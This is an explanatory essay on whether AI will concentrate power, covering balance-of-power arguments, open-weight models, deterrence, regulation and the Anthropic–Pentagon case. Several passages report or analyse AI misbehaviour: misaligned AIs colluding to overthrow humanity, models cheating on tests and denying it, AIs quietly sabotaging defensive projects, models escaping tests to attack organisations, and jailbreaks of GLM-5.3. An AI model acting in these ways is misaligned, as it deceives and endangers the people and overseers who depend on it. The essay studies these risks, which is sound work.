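A wealth fund has an advantage over taxation because the state keeps its shares and voting rights even if a company moves abroad. Personal shares offer more protection, since people could keep their dividends even if a later government became hostile. People could buy shares with a basic income instead, but Trammell and Ho note that many might save too little or invest badly. A government that hands out shares may therefore want to stop people from selling them.

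Kill switches are the most extreme option, and Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that destroying critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They include it because it resembles a strike. Workers can stop production by staying at home, and citizens who owned switches could stop some of it even when their labour was no longer needed. Kill switches are the only proposal in the table that directly replaces the leverage people would lose. The others depend on somebody continuing to keep a promise, though pensions and property rights depend on similar promises and have been fairly durable.

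### Would more owners help?

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a monopoly. If a thousand AI companies competed, each would have a reason to replace workers, and those that refused would be at a disadvantage. A monopolist could more easily afford to keep people employed, since no rival would undercut it. Drago and Laine still oppose giving one company or government control of AI, because people would have no recourse if that company or government became corrupt.

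One argument for making AI cheap and widely available draws on the history of metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could have bronze weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. But iron weapons still needed soldiers to use them, and the soldiers gained influence because their rulers needed so many of them. Cheap AI that works without people wouldn't give people that influence by itself.

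The number of companies matters less here than the number of people who share in their income. If there were a thousand companies and the richest 1 percent owned them all, everyone else would still have little to live on once wages disappeared. A single company could support the whole population if every citizen owned an equal share and its managers kept paying the dividends.

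## Would many competing AIs and developers keep power balanced?

If only one company had advanced AI, everyone else would depend on its goodwill, but if fifty companies and governments had AI of similar quality, a company that tried to dominate the rest would face forty-nine others able to resist. Coalitions of European states eventually defeated Napoleon in a similar way, although it took more than a decade of war.

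This argument can hold even if AI is powerful. Suppose an aggressor controls 10 of the world's 100 units of resources, and AI makes each of its units 100 times as effective. Its strength would be 1,000, ten times that of the whole world without AI. But if everyone else had slightly worse AI that made their 90 units 50 times as effective, their combined strength would be 4,500. Stories in which AI conquers the world often pit future AI against today's hospitals, computer networks and armies, leaving out the AI that defenders would have.

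Adding up the defenders' strength works only if they act together and if strength in one place can cancel strength in another. The second condition is roughly true of armies but much less true of engineered diseases, because owning a dangerous virus doesn't protect a country from somebody else's.

### Which side would the AIs be on?

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls the balance of power a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. He replies that it doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. In the example above, the defenders' 90 units are worth 4,500 only while their AI works for them. If it changed sides, people would have 90 or 100 units of unaided strength against 5,500, however evenly they had divided the AI beforehand.

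A lot would have to go wrong at once for competing AIs to join forces against people. Many systems would need aims that conflict with people's, and each would have to expect to gain more by joining the other AIs than by staying loyal. They would also have to agree on a plan before people, or AIs that were still loyal, noticed. Communicating would be fairly easy, but agreeing on what to do with the world afterwards seems harder.

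Copies of one model would have the least trouble conspiring, because they have the same parameters. If one copy would betray people in some situation, the others probably would too. If most of the world's AI workers were copies of three or four models, even a conspiracy of a billion agents would need only three or four distinct parties.

AIs from different developers would need some kind of deal to take power together. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, wrote in the LessWrong comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils if there were no loyal one to oppose them. Another commenter, GideonF, answered that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AIs split the world equally, each gets a third, but people could offer one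 of them 80 percent for its help against the other two. A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful.

Ruthenis's objection also applies to deals between AIs, unless they can verify one another's intentions in ways people can't. Superintelligent systems might manage that, but AIs of roughly human ability, the kind Karnofsky has in mind, might find it nearly as hard as people do. So a pact between rival developers' systems looks more plausible the further AI gets ahead of us, and a large population of merely competent AIs wouldn't reach one automatically.

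### Do AI systems go wrong in the same way?

Rival systems could conspire only if several were misaligned at the same time. That is more likely if their failures have common causes.

There are good reasons to expect AIs from different companies to go wrong for the same reasons. Developers start by training models on much the same public writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If cheating is an easier way to score well than doing the work, models at several companies may all learn to cheat. Abram Demski, a researcher who took part in the LessWrong discussion, argued that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would be using similar methods and data. He added that some AIs have already come to behave like another AI because text it wrote got into their training data. *How Could AI Eliminate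 Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure may fail together.

At least one bad habit, cheating on tests, is very widespread among AI models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on hacking tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger test with 22 models and 23 tasks. The models were supposed to break into a practice system and find a hidden code, but some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the files that ran the test. All but one model cheated, and 37 percent of apparent successes involved cheating. Instructions that forbade cheating and threatened failure cut the cheating rate from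 33 percent to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to.

The amount of cheating varies widely, though. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

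Cheating rates vary among one developer's models as well as between developers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so Google's models cover most of the range from best to worst. That suggests cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a particular model. If the other companies copied OpenAI's methods, their models would probably all cheat less, and whatever failures remained would be more alike.

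Gray Swan's averages also can't show whether two models fail together. Two models that each cheat half the time might cheat in the same scenarios or in different ones. The test doesn't measure collusion, either. An agent that fakes a result to finish a task isn't helping other AIs against people, and an agent that did plan to betray people later would have a good reason to behave well in tests. Cheating may still be connected to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later developed more serious kinds of misalignment.

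### An example with five developers

To see how much common causes matter, suppose five developers have equally powerful AI systems, each with a 20 percent chance of turning against people. Suppose also that any three systems could win together, but one or two would lose to the rest.

If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three systems go wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

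The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five systems go wrong. (The 10 is the number of ways to choose three systems out of five.) The total is about 6 percent. If the failures are fully correlated, either all five systems go wrong or none do, so the chance is 20 percent, the same as with only one developer. The table also includes a middle case, in which the failures are equally likely to be independent or fully correlated.

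| Failures | Chance that at least three go wrong | Chance that at least one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 67% |
| Equally likely to be either | 13% | 44% |
| Fully correlated | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows the opposite effect. With independent failures, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one system goes wrong. This hardly matters if the other four can contain it, but it matters a great deal if a single bad system can release a disease or disable a power grid before anyone stops it. Adding developers strengthens both effects. With 25 independent developers, the chance that a majority of their systems go wrong falls to about 0.04 percent, while the chance that at least one does rises to 99.6 percent.

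Spreading AI among independent developers also makes it less likely that most systems will be bad, but only if each system will probably turn out well. If each of the five had a 60 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that three or more would go wrong is 68 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single developer. So people who think alignment will probably fail have less reason to be reassured by having many developers than people who think it will probably succeed.

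The example assumes that systems that go wrong always cooperate and that loyal ones always resist. The danger from the first column would be smaller if bad systems sometimes fought each other, and larger if loyal systems were slow to notice an attack.

### How far behind are the models anyone can run?

The best evidence on how widely AI ability is spread comes from open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag in days, counting from the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal score on a general index of ability to the day the open model's weights became public. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Kimi matched a 64-day-old Claude model. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight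 model, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more for questions about power. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 fairly short tasks, and the seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence, but they are closer to what a real intruder does.

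The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for themselves. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the public's lag is longer than any of these figures.

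Whether a delay of a few months is short enough to keep power balanced depends on how fast the leaders are moving. It is short by the standards of most technologies, but it means a much bigger gap in capability if AI is speeding up its own development.

### Open weights without chips

Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it at scale. A university with 1,000 H100 chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run about 1,700 times as many copies. Many users of open-weight models rent chips from cloud companies, the five largest of which own most of the world's AI compute. Those companies could refuse to run a model, though they couldn't take it back from people who had downloaded it.

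Open weights give people some independence. AISI points out that users can run a model without sending its developer any data, and that the developer can't change their copy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year. So a person could soon have a private adviser that no company could turn against them, and it would be about as good as last year's best. These models are also cheap to run. By AISI's estimate, an attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

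One copy of an AI model is enough for a tenant who wants to check a contract, or for a criminal who wants to break into a badly protected clinic's computers. But competing with a company that runs ten million AI engineers requires something like ten million copies. Open weights therefore spread the ability to do harm more evenly than the ability to resist a very large rival. This is a problem for the balance-of-power argument, which depends more on spreading the ability to resist.

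### Buterin's case for stronger defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to fix this by making the world much harder to attack, an approach he calls d/acc, for defensive acceleration. In July 2025 he applied it to the AI 2027 scenario, in which misaligned AIs gain the trust of the US government and eventually kill almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin accepted the story up to that point for the sake of argument, but questioned whether the attack would succeed.

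He mainly argues that a world with such advanced technology would also have much better defences. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in buildings by then. He suggests that people might even wear devices that make and inject treatments as soon as the wearer is infected. To protect against manipulation, he wants everyone to have a loyal AI that runs on their own machine. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because the second approach requires somebody with the power to watch and punish everyone, and an AI could take over that power.

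Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, shared Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI, and accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. He also conceded that real events would probably be messier than a clean kill by disease. But he doubted that an effective defence is always available. He noted that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour that works.

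The deeper disagreement is about who would build the defences. In AI 2027, the best AIs all belong to the same misaligned group by the time the defences are needed. Demski objected that these AIs would design the filters and sensors, and could do it badly on purpose. Tom Davidson thought people might catch them. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list. If the AI kept missing good ideas, that would be evidence against it, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo answered that the evidence would never be clear enough. An AI could enthusiastically support many useful projects while neglecting the few that threatened its plans, and employees would disagree about whether this was sabotage or just a different opinion.

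Davidson's test would probably work better on AIs near the human level, because experts can still judge their work. It also works better if the company can ask a competitor's AI for a third list, so Buterin's strategy depends on much of the independence between developers that it is supposed to protect.

The two sides also disagreed about how closely a loyal AI would have to follow the leading one. Kokotajlo feared that defenders couldn't overcome a six-month lead, and said he would feel better if several US companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because the physical things an attacker needed would take years to build. The best open-weight model trails the leader by roughly three months on Raschka's measure, and by six or seven months in cyber ability on Epoch's. But a close follower isn't enough if it can't be trusted either, and InternetUA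 reports that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's tests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, asked why, if defence naturally keeps up, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. The example shows that a defence can be technically possible and still not exist when people need it, because nobody has a strong enough reason to build it in advance.

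When the makers of the web browser Firefox repair a flaw, they publish the repair before it reaches users, and attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave such repairs for six recent releases to GLM-5.3, a freely available model. For roughly $1,000 each, it produced attacks that would let a website read a visitor's files. Firefox's makers could close most of this gap by delivering repairs faster, so attackers won't necessarily win, but better AI won't protect users until slower human routines change too.

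### Restricting AI or preparing for it

In their 2025 essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strategies that depend on keeping powerful AI away from people who would misuse it. They think such restrictions would eventually fail, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, and that a society that had relied on them would be badly unprepared. They argue instead that societies should build resilience by reducing the harm misuse can do and recovering quickly from what they can't prevent. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for advertising or fraud, so they would put more effort into email filters than into making the model refuse.

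They also think that letting only a few companies develop advanced AI makes power more concentrated, because those companies face less competition. And if thousands of products use the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. In the five-developer example, this kind of restriction moves the world down the table towards fully correlated failure.

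Evidence from hacking models in 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April gave selected defenders time to find and repair thousands of flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this head start is over. GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself, and in the paper's tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if people see open-weight models as dangerous. However, their description of GLM-5.3's abilities fits the Firefox experiments.

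Narayanan and Kapoor were right that restriction wouldn't last. It held for less than six months, slightly short of what Anthropic had predicted. But it provided some of the time that Narayanan and Kapoor's own strategy needs.

Each way of releasing a dangerous model trades one risk for another:

| Who gets the model | Who could misuse it | Who gains power | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
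| The developer only | Insiders and thieves | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Insiders, thieves and partners' staff | The developer and the partners it chooses | Mostly |
| Paying customers, with safeguards | Also customers who get past the safeguards | Many users, as long as the developer serves them | Mostly |
| Anyone, as open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Everyone, but especially owners of chips | No |

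AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. The lag is also roughly how long a developer can be the only one, or one of a few, with a particular ability. A longer lag gives hospitals and power companies more time to prepare, but it also gives the developer more time to exploit its position. People who worry mainly about criminals and terrorists should therefore want the lag to grow, while those more worried about AI companies should want it to shrink.

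A developer can reduce the conflict by restricting one ability instead of a whole model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable. If a public model is excellent at law, engineering and accounting but refuses to write cyberattacks, its users still gain most of the power that honest people want. This works only while the developer keeps the weights private. It also fails where the useful skill and the dangerous one are the same, as with finding flaws in software.

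### Deterrence between states

Better filters and open models would do little to reassure a government that thought a rival country was about to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a government would turn to sabotage, because the rival might dominate the world if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of its AI. In their account, the threatened government would start by spying and quietly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

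Each state could foresee this and avoid a bid for dominance that would provoke it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance how they would respond, keep data centres away from cities and allow inspections. The aim is to prevent anyone from building an AI strong enough to overpower the rest. Unlike the balance of power that Karnofsky criticises, this arrangement doesn't depend on AIs staying loyal to different owners.

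The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in that nobody could miss a nuclear attack, while progress towards superintelligence has no such obvious moment. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so its government might attack because of a false alarm or, just as easily, wait until it was too late.

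Sabotage also mostly delays a rival. After an attack, a state can rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread the work over many smaller sites. The threat is fairly credible in 2026 because the largest sites are easy to find, but it will become less credible if developers learn to train equally good models with far fewer chips. A government that expects to lose the ability to stop its rival has a reason to attack early. Chan and colleagues treat such preemptive action as one of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see it as a source of restraint.

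Even if deterrence worked perfectly, it would balance power only among the few states that can carry out such attacks. Countries like Brazil and Kenya would have to hope that the United States and China kept restraining each other. Deterrence also wouldn't protect people in those two countries from their own leaders or companies. China might bomb an American data centre to stop a bid for world domination, but it would be unlikely to do so to stop an American president or company from using existing AI against Americans.

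## Can states, courts and markets restrain AI firms?

Deterrence between countries can't protect people from their own country's AI firms, so people have to rely on regulators, courts, investors, customers and employees. Most of these put some pressure on the leading developers during 2026.

There is a good argument that states, courts and markets can restrain AI firms. An AI company exists only because the law lets people form companies, and it keeps its chips only because police and courts will act against anyone who takes them. Its data centres stand on land that governments control and mostly draw power from grids that governments regulate. Governments can also block chip sales, and they have armies. The company depends on other people for nearly everything else, including money from investors, machines from cloud companies, work from engineers who could resign and revenue from customers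 who could cancel.

AI companies are also still small compared with states. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, about 0.06 percent of world output and roughly 1 percent of US federal spending. But revenue understates a company's influence when people depend on what it sells. For example, a city's water company takes a small share of residents' income, but they couldn't keep living in the city without its service.

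A threat to cut off a company works only if the people making the threat can manage without the company for longer than the company can manage without them. In 2026 almost everyone could still manage without any single AI developer, so conditions were fairly favourable for these checks. Institutions may learn from experience, but they will probably find it harder to restrain AI firms once hospitals and armies depend on AI.

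### Europe's new powers

The European Union has some of the broadest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request.

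The Commission soon had a reason to use them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the law covers models that escape from a test at all. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, the Commission's AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By early December it had announced no further action. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open in December or January, while a spokesperson said only that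 the Commission was assessing the replies.

Part of the delay comes from how the EU phased in the law. Developers' duties began a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone for ignoring them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The fines look too small to change firms' behavior much. Three percent of a year's revenue is about eleven days of sales. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $2 billion, less than half of what it spent on short-term compute in that quarter. A company that thinks it is in a race could treat the fine as a cost of staying in it. Losing the European market would hurt much more, but it would also hurt the European businesses that use the models, so the Commission would hesitate to go that far.

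The AI Act's exemption for research is a bigger problem, because both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If those experts are right, the Commission can police the models that companies sell but can do little about the ones they keep for themselves. Unreleased models would matter most if a developer were pulling ahead of everyone else or its AI were getting out of control.

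The AI Office is also short of people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A single frontier developer employs thousands. Regulators normally have far fewer staff than the firms they supervise, and a small office can still learn a lot if it can fine companies for not answering, but it can't check much of what they tell it.

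### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has no comparable law, but in 2026 its government showed how much pressure it can put on a developer without one. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

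According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

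Hegseth's order threatened far more than a $200 million contract. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell cloud services to the US military, so on a literal reading of the order, Anthropic could have lost most of its computers as well as many of its customers. A government that can frighten off the companies running an AI firm's data centres doesn't need to use force to restrain it.

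The Pentagon had used two different laws to apply the label, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the department could choose another supplier but had no authority to order a boycott.

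In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

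The two courts also disagreed about how much power a developer has over a government that uses its models. Lin found that Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The ban on surveillance was only a contract term. The appeals judges considered what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges noted Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Huamani quotes them as saying the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block others. Both findings can be true, because a developer has little control over a model it has already delivered but decides how the next one will behave. A customer that wants the best AI will soon need that next model.

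The state came out ahead, but Anthropic lost only its defence work and kept its other business. Its revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters, while the courts held off the broader boycott. This is good evidence that governments still have power over AI firms. It is less reassuring about power in general, because the government was using its power to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

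### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

Private citizens and nonprofits can also sue AI companies. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had publicly supported slower AI development as part of an illegal agreement among competitors. Two months later, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued most of the same companies, and Meta, to make them stop developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

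The September suit touches on a conflict between safety and competition law. Suppose four developers agree to delay their next models by six months to test them properly. Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion would welcome this. But customers would be paying for older AI during the delay, and none of the four would have to cut prices to keep up with the others. US law has treated agreements among competitors to limit what they sell as a serious offence for over a century, and it makes little difference if the companies say they meant well.

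Executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will need better evidence than speeches. The suit could still do some harm if lawyers tell their clients to avoid private talks about safety. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work could go ahead without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

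A broad antitrust exemption could let the largest developers agree on safety standards that are too expensive for any newcomer to meet. A regulator could instead publish guidance on which topics are safe to discuss, such as how to test for a particular danger, and could attend the meetings. But an agreement to slow down is the kind a regulator is least likely to approve through guidance, so developers that want one will probably need a government to order the slowdown.

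The nonprofits are asking a judge for such an order. The judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and how long they should stay on hold, and courts usually leave such choices to legislatures. Even if the suit fails, it could force the companies to hand over internal documents about the risks they expected, which would help regulators who rely on voluntary disclosures.

### Investors and a possible bust

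Investors can stop a company by declining to give it more money, without showing that it broke any law, and in the autumn of 2026 they were becoming less willing to provide it. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters found that investors were worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

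A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, which matters a lot to companies that are spending more on building than they earn. But it doesn't take away the chips a company already has, and it puts more pressure on some companies than others. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand by Mowshowitz's calculation, so it could survive a long time without new investors. A smaller developer that has to raise money every year would run out of money first.

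Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI crash, like past railroad crashes, could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the depression of the 1890s, railroads with about a quarter of US track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems. A one-gigawatt data centre that cost $38 billion might sell for $15 billion in a crash, but only to a buyer with that much money available.

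Busts don't always work this way. After the dot-com crash of 2000, optical cables laid by failed telecoms companies became very cheap, and new internet businesses benefited for years. AI chips would be less useful to newcomers after a crash, because they go out of date within a few years, whereas the cables were useful for decades. Wheeler's fear therefore seems reasonable, though newcomers might do well if they could still use chips that a crash had made nearly worthless to the big companies.

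An investment bust would slow AI down and give everyone more time to prepare for systems that could overpower people. But it would worsen the concentration of power if it left two or three developers instead of five, because customers would find it harder to leave the remaining firms and governments would find it harder to replace them.

### Who controls the companies from inside

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Founders can weaken this control by giving themselves shares with extra votes. If they own 10 of a company's 100 shares and each of theirs carries ten votes instead of one, they have 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, and the other shareholders cannot outvote them. Anthropic's founders will also have special shares once the company goes public.

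Giving founders extra votes can protect a company's principles as well as the founders' control. Ordinary shareholders might have told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, since the boycott threatened billions in revenue. But the same votes would also protect founders whose principles were bad or got worse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to guard against this, but nobody will know how well it works until it has to oppose the founders on something they care about.

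OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the decision last because the company depended on Microsoft and its staff.

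Employees had more power than anyone else that week, and they used it to bring their boss back. They could also use it against their bosses. In March 2026, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, although Anthropic competes with their employers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Employee pressure may be the check that AI will weaken soonest, because a developer that gets most of its research from AI agents has much less to fear when 700 people threaten to resign.

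### Can the law keep up?

The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won its break-up in 1911. It sued Google over internet search in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. If an antitrust case against an AI developer began in 2026 and took five years, it would end in 2031, long after some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers.

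Courts can move much faster when they only have to keep things as they are. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and within three weeks Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures against it. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, had excellent lawyers, and could point to a right that the courts already recognised. Someone who loses influence because a company's AI has become indispensable has none of those advantages.

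Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet make a similar complaint about regulation in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026). They think existing law deals best with separate wrongs to particular people and often misses changes in who has power. They also cite a mapping of AI rules which found that regulators concentrate on AI already in use, after developers have made the design choices that are hardest to undo. Europe's record fits this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after its AI tool Grok produced sexualised images of people. Victims could see those images and complain, but people have no such direct evidence of a developer's growing lead.

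Companies also help to write the rules that bind them. They can warn that strict rules will send AI development to other countries, and governments that want the jobs tend to listen. Regulators also need the companies' help to understand the technology. Anyone who wants to know whether an unreleased model is dangerous has to ask the people who built it, and even METR, which Anthropic gave access, could publish only part of what it found.

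In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that ordinary regulation will be enough, partly because of AI developers' political influence and partly because governments find it hard to coordinate. Still, the developers don't form a single lobby. Some want tests that others oppose, and a legislator can ask one company's experts to look for flaws in another's evidence.

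Governments may also come to need the companies too much to be strict with them. The US government was already in this position in April 2026, when it was discussing how to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos a few weeks after banning the company as a security risk. News reports that Lin cited in her order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The government had other suppliers of ordinary chatbots, but nobody else then had a model as good at finding flaws in software.

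### When the government is the danger

A government strong enough to control AI companies could use their AI to control everyone else. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came close to this. If he had used it successfully, the government would have taken a private company's AI and removed the company's limits on watching citizens. The appeals judges wrote that balancing the risks was up to "the President and the Secretary of War". That is a natural view of military purchasing, but it gives few people a say in how the military uses AI.

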